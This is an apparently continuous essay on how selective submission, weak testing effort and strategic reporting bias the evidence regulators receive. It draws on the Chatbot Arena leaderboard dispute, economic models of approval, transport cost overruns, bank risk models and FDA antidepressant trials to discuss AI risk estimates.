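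How much developers gained in practice is unclear. The paper gives inconsistent figures for its simulation, with a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 versions in the main text and about 100 points from testing 10 in a summary box. Arena objected that the simulation's results depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the versions differed. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking toward zero as new votes came in. Singh and colleagues did not see the final scores of the private versions, so they could not measure how much Meta gained or how much of any gain was luck. Some of any gain was probably real, since choosing among different versions also helps a developer find the better ones. Singh and colleagues disclose that several of them worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

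Arena also said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could use it, and that it published only the score of the released model. The blogger Simon Willison replied that this missed the main point, that a company could submit dozens of models and quietly withdraw all but the best. Arena's planned remedy was better than this defence. If a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, Arena would mark the released model's score "provisional" until that model had received 2,000 new votes. Like the unused questions in Hu and Tang's experiments, new votes play no part in selecting the model. Regulators often have to decide before any comparable data exist.

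### When the regulator knows about the selection

Selected evidence can be more informative than random evidence if the regulator knows how it was selected. In the example with five tests, the lowest result is on average 1.16 below the true log risk, so a regulator that accepts it uncorrected will typically underestimate the risk by a factor of nearly 15. But the lowest of five results varies less from one set of tests to the next than a single result does, with a standard deviation of 0.67 instead of 1. A regulator that knows the result is the lowest of five can therefore add 1.16 and get a more accurate estimate than one random test would give. The average of all five would be more accurate still, with a standard deviation of 0.45.

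Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021), in *Strategic sample selection*, prove a general version of this result. Showing a decision-maker the best results from a larger set, rather than the same number of random results, either always helps or always harms, depending on the shape of the distribution. With normal errors it helps. The University of Copenhagen's summary, *Strategic Sample Selection Benefitting a Decision Maker*, compares the problem to letting an exam candidate choose questions from a larger batch, where a candidate who still answers badly probably knows little.

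An earlier draft by Di Tillio and colleagues shows that selection can harm the evaluator when extreme values are common enough, which can happen if a few tests are badly faulty. Even when errors are normally distributed, the regulator has to know how many results it is not seeing, and a developer that gains from selection has little reason to disclose that number.

### How hard to look for danger

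Finding out whether a model can help someone build a weapon takes more ingenuity than counting missed collapsed lungs, because testers have to bring the ability out through *elicitation*, the prompting, tools and training they use in the test. If the model fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have tried hard enough.

Weak elicitation lowers every risk estimate, so repeating the test does not remove the bias. Suppose it makes tests understate risk tenfold on average. The system with a true log risk of −3 then passes a threshold of −4 half the time instead of 16% of the time, even if the regulator averages five such tests. Hiring a lenient outside tester would have the same effect.

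Selection is hardest to distinguish from falsehood here. A developer that stops after a week of testing has not lied unless it claims that more effort would have made no difference. If it knows of a stronger method and avoids it to keep the score down, it is deliberately biasing the estimate. A developer that is short of time will produce the same low score. To tell the two apart, the regulator would need to know what else the testers could have tried.

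### Whether to apply

Tetenov (2014), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, models approval as a game in which the regulator first commits to a test. The developer, which knows whether its product is good, then decides whether to pay for a trial. If the product is bad, the developer's expected gain from applying is

(chance of wrongful approval × value of approval) − cost of the trial

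With a 5% chance of wrongful approval, a value of $1 billion and a cost of $20 million, the expected gain is $30 million. The developer therefore applies even though it knows the product is bad, and it doesn't need to falsify anything. To deter it, the regulator must reduce the chance of wrongful approval below 2%, which is the cost divided by the value.

If the developer may reapply after a refusal with a new trial and leave out the old one, another attempt is worth just as much as the first. The developer would need 20 attempts on average, at a total cost of $400 million, to win an approval worth $1 billion.

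*A model of multiple hypothesis testing* (Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus, 2026) uses similar reasoning to show when a regulator should become stricter because a researcher has tested many hypotheses. No correction is needed if the cost of the research rises in proportion to the number of hypotheses, but the regulator should correct in full if the cost is fixed. The model covers tests of different hypotheses rather than repeats of one test, but inexpensive repetition creates a similar problem. Once a developer has built an automated test of an AI model, running it again may cost little more than the computing time.

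### When costs and private knowledge keep bad systems out

By the same calculation, expensive trials can deter companies from testing drugs they know are ineffective. Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, estimates that an average Phase III trial, the large trial that usually precedes a drug's approval, has this effect when an ineffective drug's chance of passing is below around 15%. If the chance is only 5%, a company that knows its drug is ineffective would lose money by running the trial. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) gives regulators the same rule, which is to keep the error rate below the trial's cost divided by the profit from success.

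Developers' private knowledge can reduce selection bias considerably. Suppose developers in the normal model hold back enough risky systems that the average applicant has a true log risk of −4 instead of −3, with the same spread. With a threshold of −4, the typical understatement of risk among approved systems falls from a factor of eight to less than four, and false approvals fall from 55% to 25% of all approvals. This works only if the developers know something beyond the result they submit. If they hold back only the systems that fail the official test, the regulator approves the same systems as before and the bias doesn't change.

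A developer's decision to apply can itself be evidence about its product. Shi, Bates and Wainwright (2024) show in *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* that the decision puts an upper limit on the probability the developer gave to its product being bad. Suppose approval is worth $1 billion and a bad product passes 1% of the time. A developer that pays $200 million to apply must expect at least a 20% chance of passing, so it can't be nearly sure the product is bad. If developers maximise expected profit and their beliefs are accurate, at most about 4% of approvals will then be bad. If applying costs only $20 million, up to about 50% could be bad. Shi and colleagues add that fear of lawsuits or reputational damage can also affect whether a company applies.

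In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025), the developer also chooses the size of its trial. The developer knows how effective its product is, and pays a fixed cost plus an amount for each participant. The regulator approves the product if the trial's p-value is below a published threshold. The p-value is the chance that a product no better than the existing standard would do at least as well in the trial.

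Each combination of cost and revenue has a critical threshold, at which a developer whose product only just meets the standard would break even by applying. If the threshold is any stricter, no developer with a worse product applies, so there are no false approvals to prevent and the extra strictness only deters developers with good products. The best threshold is therefore never stricter than the critical one. As the regulator relaxes the test beyond that point, false approvals rise or stay the same, and false refusals fall or stay the same.

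Hossain and colleagues then used public figures on costs and revenues to estimate this threshold for cancer drugs, heart drugs and vaccines. The usual threshold of 0.05 was about right for a drug with the median revenue in its category. For a cancer drug earning $5 billion, the critical threshold was between 0.1 and 0.2, which suggests that the usual standard may discourage companies from developing effective drugs with modest sales.

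The match is suggestive but weak evidence that the threshold deters companies from submitting ineffective drugs. The cost and revenue data are rough, with revenues for cancer drugs ranging from $1.5 billion to $50 billion, and the study did not observe which drugs companies chose not to submit. The critical threshold also falls as revenue rises, so a standard of 0.05 may not deter a company that expects an ineffective drug to become a blockbuster. Hossain and colleagues consider this unlikely because the market and later monitoring would usually reveal that the drug doesn't work. That reply is less convincing for AI systems that endanger people other than the buyer, because a model that helps criminals attack computer networks may still be very useful to its paying customers.

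A developer's uncertainty about its own product can also weaken deterrence. Tetenov shows that the cost-to-value rule still works for unsure developers under certain conditions, including that profit does not rise faster and faster with quality. In a counterexample, a developer thinks its product has a 90% chance of being harmful and worth nothing to the developer, and a 10% chance of being good and worth 20 times the cost of the trial. The developer expects to gain by applying, while the regulator expects the public to lose. AI companies that hope for a rare, enormous success may be in a similar position.

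Carpenter and Ting (2007), in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, find that a costly application can even increase false approvals. In their model, a firm knows whether its product is of a better or worse type, but neither it nor the regulator knows the exact quality. The firm can run up to two experiments, with public results, and at each stage may continue, withdraw or submit. The regulator has a higher standard than the firm. It can deter firms from submitting the worst products, but not those just below its standard, so it approves some of them.

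If submitting becomes more expensive, each application looks more credible because the firm was willing to pay. The regulator therefore approves more applications, including more that it should have refused. Higher costs do not have this effect in Tetenov's model because the regulator commits to its test in advance. High costs protect the public only if the regulator does not respond by trusting applicants more.

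When experiments are expensive, a firm with a weak product is tempted to submit early, so the regulator is suspicious of early applications. If the firm has kept paying for experiments over a long period, the regulator takes this as a sign of confidence. The model therefore predicts that false approvals will be more common for large firms, which can experiment cheaply, when development is short, and more common for small firms when it is long.

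Carpenter and Ting looked for these patterns in FDA decisions, counting serious label changes after approval and withdrawals from foreign markets as signs of error. Among larger firms' drugs with long development times, those from more experienced firms had fewer apparent errors, as predicted. For short development times, the opposite pattern was statistically significant only in a group of 18 drugs. Evidence that cheaper submission reduced errors was inconsistent.

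### Why risk thresholds invite low estimates

Many industries set *risk thresholds*, which limit the estimated likelihood and severity of harm. In American aviation, for example, the chance of a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) warns that such limits give AI companies an incentive to produce artificially low estimates. A company knows which number it needs, and because estimating AI risk involves so much uncertainty and judgement, it can often reach that number with plausible reasoning.

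They still favour risk thresholds. A risk threshold addresses harm directly, whereas the computing power used to train a model, or its score on a test, is only a proxy. Risk thresholds can put different dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, on one scale, so that companies direct their safety efforts consistently. They also make it harder for a company to estimate a risk and then ignore the result, and they leave developers free to find better or cheaper ways to reduce the danger.

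Koessler and colleagues' most important argument is that a threshold set in advance prevents motivated reasoning, in which a company looks at its risk estimate and then decides that this level of risk is acceptable. They acknowledge that a threshold also increases the temptation to lower the estimate. This is probably still an improvement, since an outsider can check the data and assumptions behind an estimate more easily than a company's opinion of what is acceptable.

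They suggest that regulators verify the estimates or require companies to involve more, and more diverse, outside assessors. A company could also divide a scenario into steps and give each to a different assessor, so that no single assessor controls the final estimate. For a biological attack, the steps might be having the idea, acquiring the material, producing more of it, preparing it for use and releasing it. But small biases would still multiply if all the assessors erred in the same direction. If each of the five understated the chance of their step by a factor of 1.6, the combined estimate would be about ten times too low.

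Koessler and colleagues conclude that, until risk estimates become more reliable, risk thresholds should inform decisions about AI models but not determine them. Risk thresholds would mainly help set *capability thresholds*, which trigger extra safety measures when a model can do certain dangerous things. Capabilities are easier to measure than risk, and release decisions would depend less directly on risk estimates. Developers would still have an incentive to understate the danger, because they can also keep a capability score low by testing less thoroughly.

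## Deception or selection: evidence from infrastructure and banking

Developers may have reasons to understate risk but not act on them, and random errors in honest estimates can also make approved systems look safer than they are. To distinguish deception from honest error, researchers need many past estimates that they can compare with outcomes. AI regulators have few such estimates. Transport projects are a useful comparison because an underestimated cost helps a project win approval, just as an underestimated risk helps an AI system. Transport planners have almost a century of finished roads and railways to study, and have argued since 2002 about why these cost more than planned.

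### One-sided errors in transport costs

*Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) collected data on 258 road, rail, bridge and tunnel projects in 20 countries, worth about $90 billion. It compared each project's final construction cost, adjusted for inflation, with the estimate available when decision makers chose to build it. Projects cost 28% more than estimated on average, and 86% went over their estimate. Estimates had not improved in 70 years. The average overrun was 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads.

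Flyvbjerg and colleagues argue by elimination that strategic misrepresentation, which they also call lying, best explains this pattern. Honest technical mistakes should fall more evenly on both sides of zero and shrink as methods improve. Optimism could explain errors in one direction, but it is hard to believe that a whole profession stayed too optimistic for 70 years without noticing.

The people who propose and build infrastructure have many incentives to understate its cost. Engineers and construction firms earn money only if a project goes ahead. American cities compete for limited federal transit grants, so a city with a realistic estimate may lose to one whose estimate is too optimistic. Promoters can leave out safety or environmental features until the project has been approved, then add them one at a time. Some say they keep estimates low for the public's benefit, because a generous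 budget would encourage contractors to waste money. The penalties for being wrong are usually small.

The most direct evidence of deception comes from Martin Wachs, a planning scholar who interviewed officials, consultants and planners involved in American transit projects. In case after case, they described having to "cook" forecasts to satisfy their superiors. One planner had repeatedly lowered a project's estimated cost and raised its passenger forecast to please a local politician. But Wachs studied few projects and acknowledged that most of the evidence was circumstantial. Flyvbjerg and colleagues say that their larger sample supports Wachs's conclusion but does not conclusively prove that lying is the main cause.

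### How selection produces the same pattern

The elimination argument leaves out selection. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Optimism bias in project appraisal*, model a decision maker who sees only noisy forecasts of what each candidate project is worth, and is more likely to choose a project with a better forecast. The forecasts are right on average across all the candidates. They derive four results:

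1. The chosen projects turn out worse than forecast on average.
2. Requiring a better forecast before choosing a project makes this gap larger.
3. If the errors are simply added to the true values, the gap is smaller for projects that are truly good, because they needed less luck to be chosen. Researchers can check this using finished projects alone.
4. The chosen projects are still better on average than projects picked at random, and a stricter standard does not reduce this advantage.

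The last result answers Flyvbjerg's later complaint that forecasts with such large errors are "garbage in, garbage out".

The first result needs a stronger assumption than the paper's, because calibrated forecasts are also right on average across all candidates, yet choosing by them creates no bias. The result does hold for unbiased forecasts, such as the estimates in the threshold model. Honest errors can also look very one-sided in that model. With a threshold of −4 and a test error of 1, about 88% of approved systems are riskier than their developers estimated, close to the 86% of transport projects that went over their estimates.

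To see how large the effect might be in practice, Eliasson and Fosgerau took 461 road and rail proposals for Sweden's 2010–2021 transport plan. They treated the listed costs and benefits as the true ones and added random errors to create forecasts. They then simulated selecting the 100 proposals with the highest forecast ratio of benefits to costs. When the errors had a standard deviation of 0.3, or about 30% of the true figure, the chosen projects cost about 15% more than forecast, and their benefits were overestimated by a similar percentage. With a standard deviation of 0.5, both figures rose to about 30%.

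Stronger competition increased the bias. Eliasson and Fosgerau copied the list ten times to create a pool of 4,610 proposals and set the noise at 0.4. When the planner chose 10% of the pool, actual costs exceeded the forecasts by almost 40% on average. A review of 21 studies of real projects found average overruns of 0% to 50%, so selection alone could produce most of the range.

This does not mean that selection did cause the one-sided errors. The noise levels were assumptions, and Eliasson and Fosgerau had no data on forecasts and outcomes that included rejected projects. Some older studies of road planning in Sweden and Norway also found that the ratio of benefits to costs had little or no influence on which projects went ahead, which would mean that selection had little effect. Eliasson and Fosgerau reply that cost almost always matters because money is scarce, and that planners drop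 many ideas before anyone publishes an estimate. A later version of the paper, *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* (2013), adds that there is substantial evidence that deception does occur. It correctly argues that one-sided errors alone do not show that forecasters lied.

Some of Flyvbjerg and colleagues' other evidence fits both deception and selection. They suggest that road estimates are more accurate because American states receive most of their road money by formula, while rail lines and bridges more often have to win a vote, which rewards low estimates. But a vote would also favour projects whose estimates were low by accident, and a formula selects for low estimates much less, so the difference in accuracy could arise without deception.

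Flyvbjerg has since acknowledged the problem in *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (Flyvbjerg and Bester, 2021), which examines 2,062 public investments in 104 countries, with average cost overruns ranging from 24% for roads to 85% for dams. He and Bester accept that if only projects that look good on paper go ahead, costs will be underestimated "even if the estimations themselves are honest and balanced". They note that this is hard and sometimes impossible to correct for, because unbuilt projects have no final cost. They still conclude that the main problem is biased forecasting.

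Their evidence is that none of the eight types of investment had overestimated costs or underestimated benefits on average. For rail, costs were 40% higher than estimated and benefits 34% lower. Selecting projects by their ratio of benefits to costs would also push both errors in these directions. The 85% overrun for dams is harder to explain by selection alone, since the estimates would have to be very noisy or the selection very strict.

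The preferred explanation has also changed. In 2002, Flyvbjerg and colleagues rejected optimism as a primary cause, arguing that planners would have learned from experience. In 2021, Flyvbjerg and Bester said optimism was the root cause of a rail company's overrun, unless the company had deliberately misrepresented the figures. If similar data can support either explanation, the direction of the errors is weak evidence of anyone's intentions.

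The size of the error also depends on which estimate researchers use. Eliasson (2024), in *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, found that 276 Swedish projects finished between 2004 and 2022 cost only 4% more on average than the estimate at the government's final go-ahead. But estimated costs had already risen by almost 60% on average between a project's first appearance in the national plan and the point when it was ready to start. For half of the projects, the increase was 20% or less. The government could formally cancel a project at several stages but rarely did, so it had in effect approved projects based on their early estimates.

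Eliasson, who also works for the Swedish Transport Administration, doubts that the agency had a motive to misreport, because its budget does not depend on the estimates for individual projects. Outside groups that wanted a particular road or railway did have a motive. An AI regulator should therefore record the estimate that existed when refusal was still a real possibility. A final estimate submitted after hospitals have signed contracts and reorganised their wards may be accurate but too late to influence the decision.

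### Measuring the two causes separately

Vilkkumaa and Liesiö (2022), in *What causes post-decision disappointment?*, analyzed data on 5,610 transport infrastructure projects with a total cost overrun of $2.77 billion. They attributed only about 24% of the overrun, or roughly $0.7 billion, to systematic bias, meaning a tendency to underestimate costs whether or not a project is chosen. They attributed the rest to selection. Deliberate misrepresentation may explain less than 24%, because systematic bias also includes honest optimism.

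Their method needs estimates for all the alternatives, but outcomes only for the chosen ones. The threshold model shows how such data can separate deception from selection. Suppose a regulator has every applicant's estimate and later learns the true risk of the approved systems. Among these, systems with an estimated log risk of −5 have a true log risk of −4 on average, and those with an estimate of −4 have a true log risk of −3.5. The regulator can extend the line through these points to the average estimate of all applicants, −3. The line gives a true log risk of −3 there, as it would if developers were honest, so estimates are right on average and selection explains the whole gap among approved systems. If the line had given −2 instead, the average applicant's true risk would be ten times what was reported, and selection could not explain that difference.

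The regulator can't do this calculation without the refused applicants' estimates, because it wouldn't know how far to extend the line. The calculation also assumes that the line stays straight beyond the approved systems and that the regulator approved systems based on the estimates alone. Misrepresentation can make the first assumption false. If only developers with dangerous systems understate their risk, and only by enough to pass, the line will bend near the threshold.

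The 24% figure may not apply to the largest projects. If all 5,610 projects were built, the average overrun was about $500,000, so most were probably small. The projects in Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl's sample cost up to $8.5 billion. Very large bridges and tunnels bring their promoters more money and prestige, which strengthens the motive to misrepresent. They may also have no close rivals, which leaves fewer competing estimates for calculating the effect of selection. And governments build so few of them that one disaster can dominate the average.

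The Channel Tunnel shows how hard it is to tell whether a single underestimate was deceptive. The 1987 prospectus for investors gave 10% as a reasonable allowance for unforeseen construction costs, and the tunnel cost twice the forecast. Flyvbjerg and colleagues regard this as deception because the estimate assumed that everything would go to plan, but someone who sincerely expected that would have written the same prospectus.

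A frontier AI model is more like the tunnel than like the 5,610 projects, because few companies can build one and approval may be worth billions of dollars. AI medical devices match the transport data better, because regulators receive many broadly similar applications.

### Banks that estimate their own risk

Banking provides stronger evidence of strategic reporting, because researchers can compare a bank's estimates that affect its costs with similar estimates that do not. Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, or capital, which absorbs losses if borrowers default. Banks generally prefer to hold less capital. Under international rules called Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, large banks could use their own models to estimate each borrower's chance of defaulting within a year. The lower the estimate, the less capital the bank needed.

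Supervisors had to approve each model first, so banks switched to the new system one group of loans at a time. For several years, a bank's risk estimates could determine how much capital it had to hold for some of its loans but not for others. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) used this delay as an experiment. They looked at firms that had borrowed from two banks, one that had already switched the relevant group of loans and one that had not yet done so. Both banks were estimating the chance that the same firm would default within a year.

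For the same firm in the same year, the estimates were 22% to 29% lower when they determined the bank's capital. For a typical borrower, that reduced the capital requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%. The lower estimates were also less accurate. In an earlier version of the study, Behn and colleagues reported that estimates used for regulation were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below actual default rates, a large error when the median estimate was 0.38%. If regulators had used actual default rates, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76%. Loans that had not yet switched did not show the same bias.

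Unlike the transport data, this study holds constant what is being estimated and varies what the estimate is worth to the bank. Ordinary noise should affect both banks alike. The gap grew with the incentive, and was larger for banks short of capital and for firms with low estimated risk, where a small reduction in the estimate saves the most capital. Banks also charged higher interest on the loans they switched, which suggests they knew these loans were riskier than reported.

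Even so, the banks may not have falsified anything. Behn and colleagues found no significant drop in a borrower's estimate when an existing loan moved to the new system. The bias was worse for new loans. The models underestimated default rates for loans made in the year after the reform by about 0.8 percentage points more in 2009, and about 1 point more in 2010, than for loans made in the year before. Selection could contribute to this, because once a model determines a bank's capital requirement, loans whose risk it understates become especially profitable, and the bank may make more of them without changing the model. A bank that does this knowingly is exploiting the model's existing errors rather than adding new ones. Behn and colleagues think the most natural interpretation is that banks "optimised" their capital requirements, but they acknowledge that others are possible.

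A study of trading risk comes closer to showing that reports change with the incentive. Large banks also hold capital against losses on the shares, bonds and currencies they trade. The amount depends on value-at-risk, which each bank calculates with its own model. At the usual 99% level, value-at-risk is the loss that a bank should exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. A bank with riskier investments should report a higher figure, but its losses should not exceed that figure more often. Frequent breaches therefore suggest that the bank has understated its risk.

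Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, counted breaches in 497 quarterly observations of 16 commercial banks from 2002 to 2013. An accurate model should produce about 0.63 breaches per quarter, and the banks averaged 0.54. Someone who checked only this average would conclude that the banks had reported honestly, or even a little cautiously.

The pattern appears when banks have more incentive to underreport, which is when their capital is low and raising money from shareholders is most expensive. When a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more breaches in the following quarter, bringing the total to about three times the usual number. This comparison allows for lasting differences between banks and for market shocks that hit them all. The kind of selection that affects approvals cannot explain the result, because banks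 have to report their risk whether it is high or low, and regulators do not keep only the favourable reports.

Bad modelling is a more serious alternative explanation. Breaches rose to an average of 1.52 per quarter in the financial crisis of 2007–2009, and the banks that ran short of capital may also have been the ones whose models failed. Begley and colleagues therefore compared banks on either side of a jump in the penalties. A bank with up to four breaches in a year faces no extra capital charge, but a fifth breach brings closer scrutiny and a higher capital requirement. A bank just below this threshold has a strong reason to report cautiously, while one just above it has already incurred much of the penalty and loses less from further breaches. Banks just above the threshold had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as banks just below it. Model quality is unlikely to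 differ so sharply between banks with four breaches and banks with five, though a few very poor models could account for part of the difference because the sample had only 16 banks.

A bank can underreport in this way without stating anything false. It chooses how much past data its value-at-risk model uses and how quickly the model responds when markets become volatile. Begley and colleagues found that the reported figures responded less to recent volatility when banks were low on capital. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova likewise found in *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks* that such banks choose less conservative methods. AI developers have similar freedom in how they elicit a model's abilities.

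### Telling the causes apart in AI

An AI regulator could look for estimates bunched at or just below its limit. Suppose many companies test X-ray systems on 400 cases each, and the regulator approves any system with 20 misses or fewer. If every company tests once and reports the result, about as many should report 21 misses as 20. If 30 companies report 20 misses and only three report 21, the limit is affecting the results that companies submit.

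Risk estimates can bunch just below the limit without anyone lying. Developers may have stopped improving their systems as soon as they passed, which produces bunching even when the estimates are accurate. They may also have repeated the test until they passed. Developers that never submit a failed test leave a gap above the limit, but this alone doesn't create a pile just below it. To narrow down the cause, the regulator could run a fresh test on the systems just below the limit. These should do about as well as before if developers really improved them to that point, but worse, by more than ordinary noise would predict, if developers retested or relabelled cases to get there.

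This method needs dozens of comparable applications, so it might work for medical devices but not for frontier models. It also misses any developer that understates its risk by a wide margin, since its estimate won't be near the limit.

The evidence from German banks suggests a more informative test, which is to compare estimates of the same system when approval is at stake and when it is not. A developer may have given its own engineers an estimate of a model's risk before it prepared an application. If the submitted figure is lower, the regulator can ask what changed. The developer's other decisions may also be revealing, as the banks' interest rates were. A company that reports a negligible risk of misuse but severely restricts its own employees' access to the model should have to explain why.

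Internal estimates differ from submitted ones for innocent reasons too, because companies often make them earlier and with less care. A regulator could avoid this problem with a lottery. Suppose every applicant must estimate how often its X-ray system misses a collapsed lung and how often it misses a fracture. For each applicant, the regulator picks one condition at random and announces that the developer's estimate will count for it, while the regulator's own test will decide the other. With enough applicants, if the average estimate for a condition is lower when it counts, the stakes must have caused the difference. Selection cannot explain it as long as the comparison includes every applicant, approved or refused.

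The lottery would show that incentives affect the estimates, but not how. When it has something to lose, a developer might falsify its results or merely search less thoroughly for failures. To establish intent, a regulator would need the kind of evidence Wachs collected, such as interviews and internal messages.

Refused applications provide another test, because honest errors cancel out across all applicants. In the threshold model's first example, approved systems are typically about eight times as risky as reported, while refused systems are typically about half as risky as reported. A regulator could retest a random sample of both groups with a more accurate method. If the errors average zero once each group is weighted by its size, selection is enough to explain the underestimates among approved systems. If the estimates are still too low on average, they were biased before the regulator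 chose among them, whether through deception, optimism or weak elicitation.

Regulators have another reason to keep track of what they refuse. Jehiel (2018), in *Investment Strategy and Selection Bias*, models investors who judge a new project by looking up past projects that gave them the same impression. The record includes only projects that were funded. If one of these looks mediocre to the new investor, the person who funded it probably saw something better in it, so the mediocre-looking projects on record have done unusually well. The investor concludes that mediocre-looking projects are worth funding and funds too many. This mistake is larger when earlier investors were more careful. An AI regulator that learns only from approved systems could likewise come to trust middling test results, because earlier reviewers had other grounds for approving the systems that produced them.

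Refused applications may still leave out too many failures, because developers drop versions that do badly in their own tests before applying. Even honest errors will then not average zero across the applications, so the regulator would need results for every version the developer tested, including abandoned ones.

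## What drug approval shows about evidence supplied by the applicant

The FDA comes closer than most regulators to seeing an applicant's failures as well as its successes. A company may not test a new drug on people in the United States until the drug has investigational status, so the agency usually knows about a trial before anyone knows the result. The company still pays for the trial, runs it and profits if it succeeds.

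Drug companies mainly have to show a benefit, while AI developers have to show that a risk is low. The same selection mechanism therefore makes estimates of drug benefits too high and estimates of AI risks too low.

### From trial protocol to FDA decision

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) describes the usual route to approval. A company tests a compound on animals, then on people, first for basic toxicity and later for safety and effectiveness in patients. The FDA follows these trials on roughly the same schedule as the company, though in less detail. The company then submits its results and manufacturing data. An application can exceed 100,000 pages, according to *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020), and the FDA approves about 60% of those it receives.

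Registering trials early protects against selective reporting. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) explains that the FDA receives each trial's protocol, or plan, before the trial starts. A company therefore can't hide a failed trial from the agency, or later pretend that the outcome with the best result was the main one.

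Requiring a drug to succeed in more than one trial makes approval by luck less likely. The FDA has traditionally asked for at least two adequate and well-controlled trials, as *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* notes. At the usual 5% significance level, a useless drug appears to work in 2.5% of trials, so it would succeed in two out of two only about once in 1,600 attempts. But the FDA does not require every trial to succeed. Turner and colleagues' study lists seven trials of the antidepressant vilazodone, of which the FDA judged two positive and five negative. The FDA approved the drug in 2011. A useless drug would succeed in at least two of seven trials about once in 80 attempts. Vilazodone may still work, but two successes are much weaker evidence when five other trials failed.

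The FDA's own analysis limits a company's freedom to choose a flattering method, because the agency's statisticians can check the result against the method named in the protocol. For example, some patients dropped out of two trials of another antidepressant, desvenlafaxine, so analysts had to decide how to treat their missing scores. The FDA used the planned method and judged both trials negative. The company's journal article combined the trials, used a different method and led with a statistically significant benefit. When Turner and colleagues combined the FDA's results for the same trials, the estimated effect was small, and the true effect could easily have been zero.

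Carpenter and Ezell add that drug companies have a reason to keep the regulator's trust. New drugs earn more than old ones, partly because of patents, so even a profitable company depends on future approvals. This discourages companies from deceiving the regulator but doesn't prevent honest mistakes.

Studies done after approval can correct for selection because their results played no part in the decision. *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics* found that 97 of the 110 new drugs and biologics (medicines made from living cells) approved from 2009 to 2012 came with at least one required follow-up study. Companies often finish these studies late, if at all. Carpenter and Ezell cite a review of drugs approved in 2008, which found that companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 study commitments five years later.

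### The same trials in journals and in FDA files

Because the FDA holds results that companies never published, researchers can measure how much selective reporting would have misled it. Turner and colleagues compared the agency's files with journal articles on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants approved between 1987 and 2002. The FDA considered about half of the trials positive, and journals reported almost all of these accurately. Only 11% of the rest were reported accurately, and the others were either unpublished or presented as successes.

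The trials measured each drug's benefit as how much more patients improved on the drug than on a placebo, divided by the standard deviation of the patients' scores. The average benefit was 0.31 in the FDA's files and 0.41, about a third higher, in the journals. For individual drugs, the FDA figure was 10% to 41% lower than the published one, according to *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*.

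Reporting later improved. Among 30 trials of four antidepressants approved from 2008 to 2013, journals accurately reported all 15 positive trials and 7 of the 15 negative ones. The average effect size was 0.24 in the FDA's files and 0.29 in the journals. Turner and colleagues think new rules requiring companies to register trials publicly were a major reason for the improvement, though they acknowledge that lawsuits and bad publicity might have had the same effect. The sample was small and covered only one class of drugs.

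Much of the remaining gap came from vilazodone, whose benefit was 0.16 in the FDA's files and 0.28 in the journals. The gap almost disappears if the comparison includes only doses that the FDA clearly approved. But the FDA approves doses based on which ones succeeded in trials, so this comparison leaves out many of the failures.

An AI regulator that relied on developers' published test results would be in the same position as the journals' readers. Even the FDA's files do not remove selection entirely. Turner and colleagues studied only approved drugs, and some of these were probably approved because their trials happened to go well.

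### How much significant trials exaggerate

Van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020), in *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, estimated the size of this effect from 23,747 randomised trials in the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews. They divided each trial's estimated effect by its standard error, the typical size of its random error. A trial is statistically significant at the 5% level if this ratio is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

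Nobody knows the true effects, but the spread of these ratios shows how large they typically are. Random error alone would give the ratios a variance of 1, so any variance beyond that must come from real effects. Subtracting 1 from the total variance reverses the calculation in the threshold model, which added the two variances.

The median true effect was 0.84 standard errors, which gives a trial about a 13% chance of reaching significance. If a trial only just reaches significance, its estimate is typically 1.7 times the true effect. Van Zwet and colleagues stress that this doesn't mean researchers planned their trials badly. They usually plan for an effect large enough to matter to patients, and many treatments turn out to have a smaller one.

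Trial results that only just reach statistical significance are also hard to repeat. *Empirical Bayes learning from selectively reported confidence intervals* (2025) cites an estimate, based on Cochrane data, that an exact repeat of such a trial would reach significance only about 29% of the time.

The exaggeration is probably smaller in the trials behind FDA approvals, since the Cochrane database includes many small studies and larger trials have smaller errors. The newer antidepressant trials, for example, had a median of about 440 participants. *Analysis of Mandatory Post‐Marketing Surveillance Studies Supports Revised Regulatory Requirements in Korea* (2026) examined 24 mandatory follow-up studies, 22 of which measured effectiveness, and judged none of the results significantly out of line with the earlier trials. Because these studies had no comparison groups, they could not separate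 a drug's effect from improvement that would have happened anyway, so they do not rule out exaggeration in the earlier trials.

### Why access to every trial matters more than a stricter significance level

A regulator that demands stronger statistical evidence to guard against exaggerated results may make the exaggeration worse. Van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, prove that a stricter significance level increases the exaggeration among significant results, just as a stricter threshold did in the threshold model. They warn that proposals to lower the significance level may therefore backfire.

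Suppose a company runs five equally large trials of a drug whose true effect is one standard error. The table compares three rules and shows how often a useless drug would pass.

| Rule | Effective drug passes | Useless drug passes | Average exaggeration when the effective drug passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company submits its best trial, 5% level | 60% | 12% | 2.6 times |
| Company submits its best trial, 0.5% level | 16% | 1.2% | 3.2 times |
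| Regulator averages all five, 5% level | 61% | 2.5% | 1.3 times |

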